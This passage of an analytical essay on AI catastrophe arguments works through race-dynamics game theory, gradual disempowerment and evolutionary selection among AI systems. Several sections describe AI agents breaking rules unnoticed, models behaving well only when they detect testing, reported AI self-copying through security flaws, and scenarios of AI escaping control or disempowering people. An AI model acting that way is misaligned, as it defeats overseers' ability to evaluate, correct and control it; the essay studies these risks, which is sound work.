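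At first, a wave of departures would probably produce more testimony. Former employees no longer depend on the company for a salary, although confidentiality agreements may still limit what they can disclose. But their knowledge would quickly become outdated. If the length of tasks that models can do keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold in a year, and someone who left the year before would know little about the newest systems.

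Departures would also change what the remaining staff appear to believe. If 60 people on a safety team of 100 think the risk is severe and 50 of them leave, only 10 of the remaining 50 hold that view. A survey would find that concern had fallen from 60% to 20%, although nobody had changed their mind. The company could then truthfully report that most of its safety staff were not alarmed. Fewer people inside would also be inclined to notice a problem and report it. Hubinger and Marks could speak about the state of Anthropic's alignment work in September because they were still doing that work.

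Benton's move avoids some of this loss, because an evaluator can leave the payroll and keep some of the access. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff have had nearly the same access to Anthropic's internal tools and systems as the company's risk team since 15 October, and Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish. But Anthropic can still withdraw that access, and six people cannot replace everyone who might accept Bengio's invitation.

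None of this refutes Bengio, whose main aim is to slow the race rather than to preserve insiders' testimony. If safety teams mostly help companies release more dangerous models, losing some of that testimony could be worth it. That depends on how much the departures would slow the companies and whether their replacements would be less careful.

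## The argument from game theory

The argument that a race between AI companies is dangerous has only a few premises, and readers can check whether the conclusion follows without relying on Bengio's word or anyone else's.

Several developers are trying to build very powerful AI, and none of them can stop the others. Each would rather win than let a rival win, but precautions take time, so a careful developer is more likely to come second. A developer that skips a precaution improves its own chances, while everyone, including the careful developers, shares the added risk of a powerful system getting out of control. If all of them reason this way, the total risk is higher than any of them would have chosen for the group. Researchers call these incentives race dynamics.

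The premise that caution slows a developer down is the easiest to doubt. Some safety work makes a product better, since customers want a model that does what they ask. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) also point out in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the think tank RAND, that a developer in a hurry might cause small accidents, and a public backlash could then slow it down. But the argument only requires that some precautions cause delay, as several extra months of testing before a release clearly would. The companies' staff accept the premise about competition, since in their July statement they gave competitive pressure as the reason no company can slow down alone.

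Even so, the conclusion doesn't follow from these premises alone. Whether developers would really rush depends on how dangerous rushing is.

### A game with two developers

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In an example with invented numbers, two developers each choose between caution and rushing. The winner gets 100, the loser gets nothing, and both lose 100 if there is a catastrophe. If both are cautious, there is no catastrophe and each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 50. If only one rushes, it wins 90% of the time when there is no catastrophe.

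Suppose first that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if one developer rushes and 20% if both do. A developer that rushes against a cautious rival can expect 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 71, and the rival can expect 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. If both rush, each can expect 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20. The table shows what one developer can expect at this level of risk and at two higher ones.

| Risk if one rushes, and if both do | Both cautious | Rushing against a cautious rival | Both rush | Caution against a rival that rushes |
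|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20% | 50 | 71 | 20 | −1 |
| 25%, 40% | 50 | 42.5 | −10 | −17.5 |
| 30%, 50% | 50 | 33 | −25 | −23 |

With risks of 10% and 20%, a developer does better by rushing whatever its rival does. It gets 71 rather than 50 if the rival is cautious, and 20 rather than −1 if the rival rushes. Both developers therefore rush and get 20 each, although they would get 50 each if both were cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that two mathematicians at RAND devised in 1950 and that is named after a story about two suspects questioned separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray. A promise to be cautious is worth little in such a game, because each side gains by breaking it.

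With risks of 25% and 40%, a developer with a cautious rival does better by being cautious too, since 50 is more than 42.5. If the rival rushes, it still does better by rushing. Game theorists call this a coordination game, or a stag hunt. It has two Nash equilibria, one where both developers are cautious and one where both rush, because in each case neither can do better by changing only its own choice. Neither has a reason to break an agreement to be cautious as long as it trusts the other. With these payoffs, a developer should be cautious if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be cautious.

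At 30% and 50%, caution is the better choice even against a rival that rushes, so two developers who understood the danger would stop racing without a treaty.

So the same premises can lead to a race, a problem of trust or no race at all, depending on the risk of catastrophe. That risk depends partly on technical questions, such as how often hurried training produces a system with dangerous aims and how much a few more months of testing would help. It also depends on whether people could contain such a system, which is partly a question about institutions. An economist who understood game theory but not neural networks couldn't say which row of the table describes the real world.

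The payoffs matter as well. With the ones above, the prisoner's dilemma ends once the risk from a single developer rushing passes about 21%. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, uses a simpler game in which the alternative to building superintelligence is that nobody builds it and nothing changes. A lone builder then gains only if the expected value of winning exceeds the expected loss from doom, so the game changes at

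P(doom) = W / (W + D)

where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad doom would be. If the two are equally large, the threshold is 50%. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 10%, which is no higher than the risk some AI executives say they expect. Whether doom is nine times as bad isn't a technical matter. One reader of the post observed that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning enormously, because the alternative is a normal death.

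### When one side's caution makes little difference

In the table, a second developer that rushes adds to the danger, which gives it a reason to hold back. Suppose instead that its rival is going to rush and that the risk is 90% whether or not the second developer joins in. Rushing then gives the second developer 0.1 × 50 − 90, or −85, and caution gives it 0.1 × 10 − 90, or −89. Rushing is still slightly better, even with a 90% risk of catastrophe.

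*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds a theory of the AI race on this effect. Investors facing a large, irreversible gamble usually do well to wait, and more so the more costly a mistake would be. But if a catastrophe hurts both sides equally whoever causes it, the harm counts equally against going ahead and waiting, so it cancels out of each player's decision. That leaves only the fear of being beaten, so raising the stakes doesn't make anyone more careful.

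This is correct if one side's caution does nothing to reduce the danger, but that is a strong assumption. If each hasty project has its own chance of going wrong, two are more dangerous than one. A developer that holds back may also find precautions that its rivals can copy. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much one careful developer lowers the total risk, which almost nobody in the public debate mentions.

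### Players who misjudge the risk

Game theorists usually assume that players know the odds, but AI developers disagree about them and act on their own estimates. Suppose the true risks are 30% and 50%, but both developers believe they are 10% and 20%. Both will rush, each expecting a payoff of 20, although the true expected payoff is −25.

A single developer who underestimates the risks can endanger everyone. If one developer knows the true risks and the other believes they are lower, the first will be cautious, the second will rush, and everyone will face a 30% chance of catastrophe. With ten developers instead of two, it is more likely that at least one badly underestimates the danger. This is a good reason to care what AI researchers believe, even if their beliefs are poor evidence of the true risk, because developers will act on similar beliefs.

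Unnecessary caution can also do harm, which the game leaves out. Two developers who are cautious for no reason still get 50 each, even though their delay might postpone a medicine that people need.

### How rivalry and information change the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each of any number of teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI. That AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

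A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with no enmity is just as happy for a rival to succeed safely. At an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same level of safety, s. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning but also makes a disaster more likely if it wins. These effects balance at s = μ/(en), where e is the level of enmity, so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. The risk rises with enmity and the number of teams, and falls as μ rises, because capability then matters more than cutting safety.

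Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
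| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, teams take more risks when they know how they compare with their rivals. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a strong team that sees a rival close behind cuts its own precautions to stay ahead. Teams without this knowledge have no such reason to adjust. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) partly supports this account, as it found that falling behind pushed players towards unsafe choices. In any single round of that game, two reckless players do better than two careful ones. Over a whole race, two careful players can expect 59 points each, while two reckless players can each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Two reckless players therefore do worse than two careful ones once the risk of disaster passes about 13%.

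Adding teams can reduce the danger. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, the winner is probably a strong team with no need to cut corners on safety, and adding teams makes that more likely. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

These percentages are not forecasts, and so many of them are high because Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Nobody has measured μ or e for real companies, and a safety level of 0.6 doesn't correspond to anything an engineer could check. The model is useful for showing which changes would help if its assumptions are roughly right. In the model, merging teams or building trust between them usually lowers the risk.

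### Repeated play and hidden progress

A common objection to race models is that real competitors meet repeatedly. Someone who cheats today can expect retaliation tomorrow, and game theorists have known for decades that this threat can keep selfish players cooperating. The threat works only if nobody knows which round will be the last. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known final round, players have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the first round.

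Abraham and colleagues apply this to two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence, where the game ends once one of them succeeds. In each round, each country either proceeds at a normal pace or accelerates, and both get some benefit from ordinary progress until the breakthrough. Suppose that accelerating improves a country's expected result from the breakthrough by 18 units, after subtracting the added risk. If each country must commit to one policy, and each round has a 10% chance of bringing the breakthrough, the normal pace is stable if it earns at least 2 units more per round than accelerating does. If the chance is 50%, it must earn at least 18 units more. Abraham and colleagues also consider an agreement under which a single violation makes both countries accelerate for good, and this threat is also strongest when the breakthrough is far away. Repeated play therefore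 helps least when everybody thinks the breakthrough is near, as leading AI companies now say they do. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without any government making them. In their model, each company can change its speed at any moment, and safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of the companies' top speed. While the more advanced company's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, there is a constant threat of a disaster that would end both companies' profits.

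Their results depend on the level of threat, measured as a rate of disaster per unit of time. Let α be the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which it shrinks as its rival advances, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of its top speed. If the threat is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain a safe pace. If it is between that value and (1 − g)α, they may settle into either racing or restraint. Above (1 − g)α, racing against a rival that always races no longer benefits a company. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If g rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier as well as reducing the danger directly.

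The middle range resembles the coordination game above, since both companies would prefer restraint but neither can achieve it alone. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses about 1.5% of its expected profit, enough to make slowing down a mistake. The low range is worse in one respect than a prisoner's dilemma, because both companies earn more by racing and so have no problem to solve, while the rest of society still bears the risk. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the companies care about a disaster only because of the profit they would lose, and note that restraint would be easier if the companies also cared about everyone else's losses.

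Two further results bear on AI companies today. If safety research has already fallen far behind, the leader does best to race forever, so an agreement becomes harder to reach the longer people wait. Secrecy also makes restraint harder, because a company that can keep its newest model to itself for a while can build a lead before its rival can respond. At moderate levels of danger, restraint survives only if this delay is short. Anthropic's risk report showed that in July 2026 only the company's own staff could use its best model.

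This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where knowledge makes the race more dangerous. But the teams in that paper choose once and can't respond to one another, so they can use information only to decide how many precautions to drop. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can use it to detect cheating. Openness between rivals probably helps if they have an agreement to enforce, but may do harm otherwise.

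Fudenberg and Koh write that Dario Amodei called for slower development in September 2026 and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. These calls don't show whether the companies are in a coordination game, where trusting each other would be enough, or a prisoner's dilemma, because players in a prisoner's dilemma would also like everyone to slow down together. A company slowing down alone would be more informative. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin thinks the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

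### Races between states

A government could make all the companies in its own country slow down, but not companies abroad. In the United States, opponents of a slowdown usually point to China. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026) reports Donald Trump's warning that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage. China seems just as suspicious. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic".

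*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) shows how a government could sensibly choose to risk human extinction. Suppose that American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they regard Chinese supremacy as no better than extinction, building it looks like the smaller risk. The choice depends heavily on how bad they think Chinese supremacy would be. If they thought it only a third as bad as extinction, and expected China to keep control of its system, the 20% chance would be equivalent to a less than 7% chance of extinction, and they should hold back.

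Katzke and Futerman then argue against racing from a premise that its supporters accept. People who want the United States to race believe that superintelligence could defeat the armed forces of any great power. If so, a superintelligence that escaped control would also threaten the country that built it. China would have good reason to attack an American project before it was finished, and whoever controlled a successful one could overpower the institutions of their own country. This argument is persuasive against anyone who holds that belief but, as Katzke and Futerman recognise, has much less force against someone who expects AI to bring large but gradual advantages.

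They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, their name for a coordination game, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that the other will, so verification could be far from perfect. But in the two-developer coordination game above, the threshold was 50%. Both sets of payoffs are invented, so they show only that an agreement might survive some doubt, not how much doubt would be too much.

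*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when pausing work on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. If two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and luck plays only a small part, a joint pause is stable when each state thinks losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. Pausing while the other state races makes sense only if losing control is about 8.9 times as bad. If one state is well ahead, the leader may also pause out of fear while the weaker state races because it sees a chance to overtake.

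Two of this paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but anyone can check the algebra. The 15% is harder to defend. Roussel and colleagues take it from surveys of AI researchers, mainly the one by Grace and colleagues, in which the typical answer was 5% or 10%. If racing carries a 5% risk instead, the threshold for a joint pause rises from 1.6 to 2.9. The argument's most important number therefore depends on expert opinion, which game theory was supposed to avoid, and the experts polled mostly had not studied the question.

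### Deterrence, inspection and past treaties

States could rely on threats instead of trust. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence modelled on nuclear deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If any state makes a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, by bombing its data centres. Hendrycks et al. think the great powers are already in this situation.

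Such a threat could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. In the first row of the table above, a lone developer that rushes can expect 71. If sabotage would leave it with nothing, a 30% chance of sabotage is enough to bring this below the 50 it gets from caution. But the calculation leaves out what happens after an attack, when a government whose data centres have been bombed may not simply return to caution. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. For the threat to work, rivals must also notice a dangerous project in time and agree on what counts as one, and they would need computer scientists' help with both.

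Past arms agreements show that rivals can restrain themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply and still signed treaties that removed thousands of nuclear weapons. But the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret bioweapons programme after joining it.

Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman to explain why arms agreements are rare. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a country is keeping to the agreement, but a country that shows them too much gives away secrets its enemies could use. This trade-off is mildest when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian equipment and isn't part of everyday economic life. Most AI meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need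 enormous data centres that satellites can see.

A satellite can find a data centre but can't see what its chips are computing. The companies that build the most advanced models also sell AI to ordinary customers, which makes a separate military-style project harder to pick out than Katzke and Futerman hoped. Katzke and Futerman admit that control would be more difficult if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with far fewer chips. Computer scientists are the people to judge whether that is possible, and whether a chip could report how it is being used without revealing anything else. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties.

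People still propose agreements. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, recommended a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. Under its plan, companies would disclose almost everything about their models except the weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. The group knows that neither government is likely to listen soon. That political forecast can't be derived from a payoff table, which can show that an agreement would be stable if both sides reached it but not whether they will reach it.

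### Losing control without a winner

In all of these models, somebody wins a race or causes a disaster. Other researchers think that competition could remove people from power without either. Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the classification of extinction scenarios discussed earlier, describes several versions of this scenario in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

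In one scenario, software becomes able to do a manager's job. Companies without it make decisions more slowly and fall behind, so nearly all of them adopt it. Automated companies start to trade mainly with each other in materials, construction and energy, until together they can run without any people. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can show a court that the companies are doing harm. Countries with strict rules loosen them or lose business to countries without any. People become sure that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival only after everyone depends on the companies, and farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen run out.

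Critch then changes the details, so that in one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed. The ending stays the same because competition to produce more drives every version. Critch compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Likewise, fixing or shutting down one AI system or company wouldn't change the outcome if another took over its role.

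The early steps are easy to believe, since companies already adopt software to keep up with competitors. The later steps need more support, because a company's AI might serve its shareholders faithfully, which would include preserving the food and air they need to live. The story ends in extinction only if the systems' aims diverge from their owners' or the owners lose the ability to act together. Critch includes the first condition, because in his story the companies' real objectives are networks of numbers that training shaped to produce good business results. His story is therefore partly about misalignment, and its likelihood depends on the same technical questions as Carlsmith's argument.

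*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) relies less on misaligned machines. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well mainly because they need people. In the United States, pay for work equals about 60% of the economy and consumer spending about 70%. People can buy coffee because many others earn money by growing, shipping and serving it, and because the buyers earn money from their own work. If AI did nearly all the work more cheaply, people would lose the influence that wages give them. Governments funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to care what citizens thought, and soldiers and officials replaced by machines could no longer refuse orders.

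Competition makes this hard to resist, because a company that insists on human approval for every decision is slower than one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect the pressure to spread from one part of society to another, as companies that profit from automation use their money to influence laws and public opinion. In the milder of two outcomes they describe, people remain rich but control a shrinking share of what happens. In the more extreme one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. They think nobody has a plausible plan for preventing this, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

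*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. AI would have to become better than people at almost everything, including work in which customers want a human being. As of late 2026, progress shows little sign of stopping, but a system that can do a long programming task can't necessarily run a farm. Researchers in AI and robotics can say more about this than economists.

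Political scientists can examine the claim about governments without any AI, because some states are already funded by money that their citizens don't earn. Many governments with large oil revenues are undemocratic, as Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning would predict. Norway is an exception. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it put most of the money into a public fund. Its voters kept their power even though the state came to depend less on their taxes. But they still had jobs, and nobody has seen what happens to a democracy whose citizens have no jobs.

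## The argument from evolution

Race models attribute danger to developers' decisions, but evolution can produce a result that nobody chose, because whatever gets copied most becomes common.

People use evolution in two arguments about AI. The first is that AI systems will face selection pressure, meaning that systems with certain traits will consistently survive or spread better than others, and that these traits will be bad for people. The second uses human evolution as an analogy for training. Evolution selected human ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who want many other things. Similarly, a company that trains an AI to be helpful may get a system that wants something else.

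Either argument could be right even if the other is wrong. Selection pressure could be dangerous even if training gave every developer exactly the system it asked for, because developers who asked for ruthless systems might win the most customers. The training analogy could hold even for a single AI with no competitors.

### Natural selection among machines

The idea of selection among machines is almost as old as Darwin's theory. Samuel Butler, a classics graduate who was farming sheep in New Zealand, obtained *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. In June 1863 he wrote to a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of such ideas. In the letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler traces "mechanical life" back to the lever, the wedge and the pulley. He predicts that "the machines will hold the real supremacy over the world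 and its inhabitants" and that people will be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He calls for the destruction of every machine.

Many early predictions of this kind assumed that evolution drives life towards perfection, which made machines look like the next step. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reject that assumption as outdated. They disagree with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, but credit him with a rigorous definition of natural selection.

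In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. If they are also more intelligent than people, humanity could lose control of its future.

The premise about AI development relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals must differ (variation), later individuals must resemble the ones they came from (inheritance), and some variants must spread more than others (differential success). None of these conditions requires genes. Hendrycks illustrates them with web browsers, which differed from one another, kept most of their features from version to version, and gained or lost users. Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft built its replacement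 on the same foundation as Google's Chrome.

AI systems easily meet these conditions. Companies build many different models, reuse code, data and training methods from earlier ones, and keep developing those that customers like. But Hendrycks also lists car designs, legal systems and musical genres among the things that evolve in this sense, so meeting the conditions does not show that something is dangerous. The danger depends on which traits succeed and whether the things that have them can act on their own.

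Hendrycks expects some of the successful traits to be harmful. An AI system that is closely tied into a company's daily operations, and therefore costly to remove, will probably last longer than one the company can easily switch off. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it may make more money. An AI that only appears useful can also sell well if customers can't tell the difference.

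Hendrycks defines selfishness as behaviour that spreads an individual's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not it is intended. Male lions, for example, kill cubs fathered by rivals without knowing anything about genetics. The definition is very broad, since it covers an AI that takes over someone's job and would also have covered a power loom. His conclusion is easy to accept if selfishness means only this, but a threat to human control requires something stronger, such as systems that deceive people or resist being switched off.

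Natural selection can also produce altruism, for example when animals help their relatives or return favours. Hendrycks doubts that this would protect people. He argues that AI systems would have more in common with each other than with humans, and that once they could do everything better than people, they would have little to gain from human cooperation.

He argues from the history of AI that competition already makes it less safe. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Its successors taught themselves to play and were better, but nobody could read their reasoning in the same way. Large language models then had abilities that their makers had not expected. This history shows developers giving up transparency for performance, but not that the systems became more selfish in the sense that would threaten anyone.

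### The Price equation and a worked example

Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 and which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is how much of the trait an individual has, and w is the number of successors it leaves. Δz̄ is the change in the population's average z, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov(w, z) is the covariance between w and z, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more successors. In the last term, Δz is the difference in z between a successor and the individual it came from, and E(w × Δz) averages this difference over the population, giving more weight to individuals with more successors.

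Lewontin's conditions correspond to parts of the equation. Without variation, or without differences in success, the covariance is zero and selection has no effect. If successors don't resemble their predecessors, the last term can cancel the effect of selection. The equation is true of every population by definition, so it can't show that selfish AI will spread, and someone still has to find out what the covariance is.

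Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of AI agents break rules when nobody is likely to notice. Breaking rules makes them more productive, so in each round customers make 1.1 copies of each rule-breaker for every copy of each honest agent. Let z be 1 for an agent that breaks rules and 0 for one that doesn't, so z̄ is the rule-breakers' share. In the first round, the covariance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1, or 0.00099, and w̄ is 1.001. If every copy is perfect, the last term is zero and the share rises from 1% to about 1.1%.

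Suppose the ratio of rule-breakers to honest agents starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 10% every round. Because 1.1^49 is about 107, rule-breakers pass half the population after 49 rounds, and they exceed 99% after 100. Reaching half takes 49 years if a round is an annual product release, but only seven weeks if agents are copied and replaced every day. This is why Hendrycks emphasizes how quickly AI generations could pass.

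Buyers and regulators can change this result by penalising the trait, as the table shows. Each row starts with rule-breakers at 1%.

| What happens to rule-breaking agents each round | What happens to their share |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Passes 50% after 49 rounds |
| Inspectors withdraw 5% of them | Passes 50% after 105 rounds |
| Developers retrain 5% of them to follow rules | Levels off at 45% |
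| Inspectors withdraw 20% of them | Falls below 0.1% after 19 rounds |

Withdrawing agents reduces the covariance, while retraining them changes the last term of the equation. If inspectors withdraw 20% of rule-breakers, each rule-breaker leaves an average of 0.88 successors (1.1 × 0.8) for every one that an honest agent leaves. Even if inspections began only after rule-breakers had become the majority, their share would fall below 1% within 37 rounds. The trait declines whenever inspectors remove more than one in eleven rule-breakers. Whether selection works for or against people therefore depends on the share of rule-breakers removed, which nobody has measured for real AI systems.

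The calculation assumes that all rule-breakers are equally easy to catch. Suppose instead that one agent in 100,000 breaks rules in a way that inspectors never detect. Inspectors soon remove almost all the other rule-breakers, but the undetected kind keeps its full 10% advantage and makes up more than half the population after 121 rounds.

Viruses and bacteria evolve in much this way. *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels, warns about AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they compare imperfect control of such systems to antibiotics, which kill the vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. The comparison holds only if a resistant variant already exists and inspectors don't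 improve their methods over those 121 rounds.

### Wolves, dogs and customers

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dog breeding does too, and it has produced many meek and obedient animals. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from having puppies, so aggression towards people lowered a dog's chance of leaving descendants. Selection reliably produces selfishness when it is blind, meaning that no intelligent agent chooses which individuals reproduce. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks establishes natural selection in Lewontin's broad sense, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

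Biologists usually call a species domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI is thoroughly domesticated by that test, because companies decide which models to train, copy, release and retire. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. If companies reject models that show signs of deceit or power-seeking, those traits are a disadvantage.

AI development also differs from biological evolution in other ways. Companies borrow ideas from each other's models, whereas most animals inherit only from their parents. Engineers can redesign a system completely instead of waiting for small mutations to accumulate. These differences make biological evolution a less reliable guide to how AI will develop, but they don't make AI safe. Boudry and Friederich point out that domesticated doesn't mean harmless. Some people breed dogs to attack, and an army could select AI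 systems for killing.

In an appendix, Hendrycks explains that he doesn't distinguish natural from artificial selection because people who choose between AI systems are themselves under competitive pressure. A company that selects a less ruthless agent may lose to one that selects a more ruthless agent, so competition influences its choice more than its managers' preferences do. Once a system is part of essential services, removing it may not be feasible. He would therefore probably respond to the comparison with dogs by saying that AI companies lack the freedom breeders had to choose which puppies to keep.

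Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can reward safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and regulators punish them. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

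These examples show that competition doesn't always select for danger. But passengers care about crashes because a crash would harm them, whereas a company whose AI misleads a regulator may benefit while other people are harmed. Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that AI has far more uses than a reactor, and that engineers understand reactors much better than AI. The outcome depends on whether the people harmed can impose a penalty large enough to cancel the advantage, which was one agent in eleven in the worked example.

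A different objection to the comparison, from Müller and colleagues, is that breeders selected animals for traits such as fur colour or milk yield, which don't affect whether people can control them, while companies select AI for intelligence, which could help a system escape control. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that programmers have selected chess programs for skill for decades, and the programs are no harder to control even though they easily beat every human player. Like Gowers's chess comparison, this example is a poor guide to agents that work on real computers, where getting around an obstacle is often part of the job.

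*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry responds that dog breeders also judged only behaviour and appearance, since they knew nothing about genes. But insiders report that AI models, unlike dogs, now often detect that they are being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests would therefore pass if it were judged by its behaviour in them.

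Boudry and Friederich think this objection is nearly circular, because an AI would hide selfish motives only if it already had them. They also think a Darwinian version would need deception to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. It is fair to ask for evidence of this, but the undetected agents in the worked example needed no motive to hide anything, since they spread because inspectors happened to miss them.

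### What happens if AI escapes its breeders

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that AI systems that copied themselves without human control would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", after domestic animals that return to the wild. Selection would then favor whatever helped a system survive and multiply. Boudry supports a ban on releasing AI agents that replicate themselves.

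Researchers disagree about how close AI systems are to evolving and how bad it would be if they did. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They recognise that evolution did not cause this behaviour, but think it could allow evolution to begin. Evolution also requires the copies to differ in ways that they pass on. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating.

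Boudry expects that escaped AI systems would be hard to eradicate but would not end the world. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades, with neither side winning permanently. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and predators rarely eat all their prey. These reassuring examples cover only some of the evidence from evolution. Boudry mentions in a footnote that humans drove several species of large animals to extinction, but dismisses this as a contest between a uniquely intelligent species and some "large and dumb animals". People who worry about superhuman AI have a very similar contest in mind. His better point is that escaped systems would also have to compete with AI under human control.

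Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador drew a broader reassurance from evolution in 2019, arguing that humans want to dominate because natural selection gave them that desire, and that AI has no such history. If Hendrycks is right about selection among AI systems, AI is acquiring such a history now. LeCun and Zador's argument is stronger if Boudry and Friederich are right that people control the selection. But it can't rule out AI systems that acquire dangerous aims during training, or that seek power because power helps with almost any goal.

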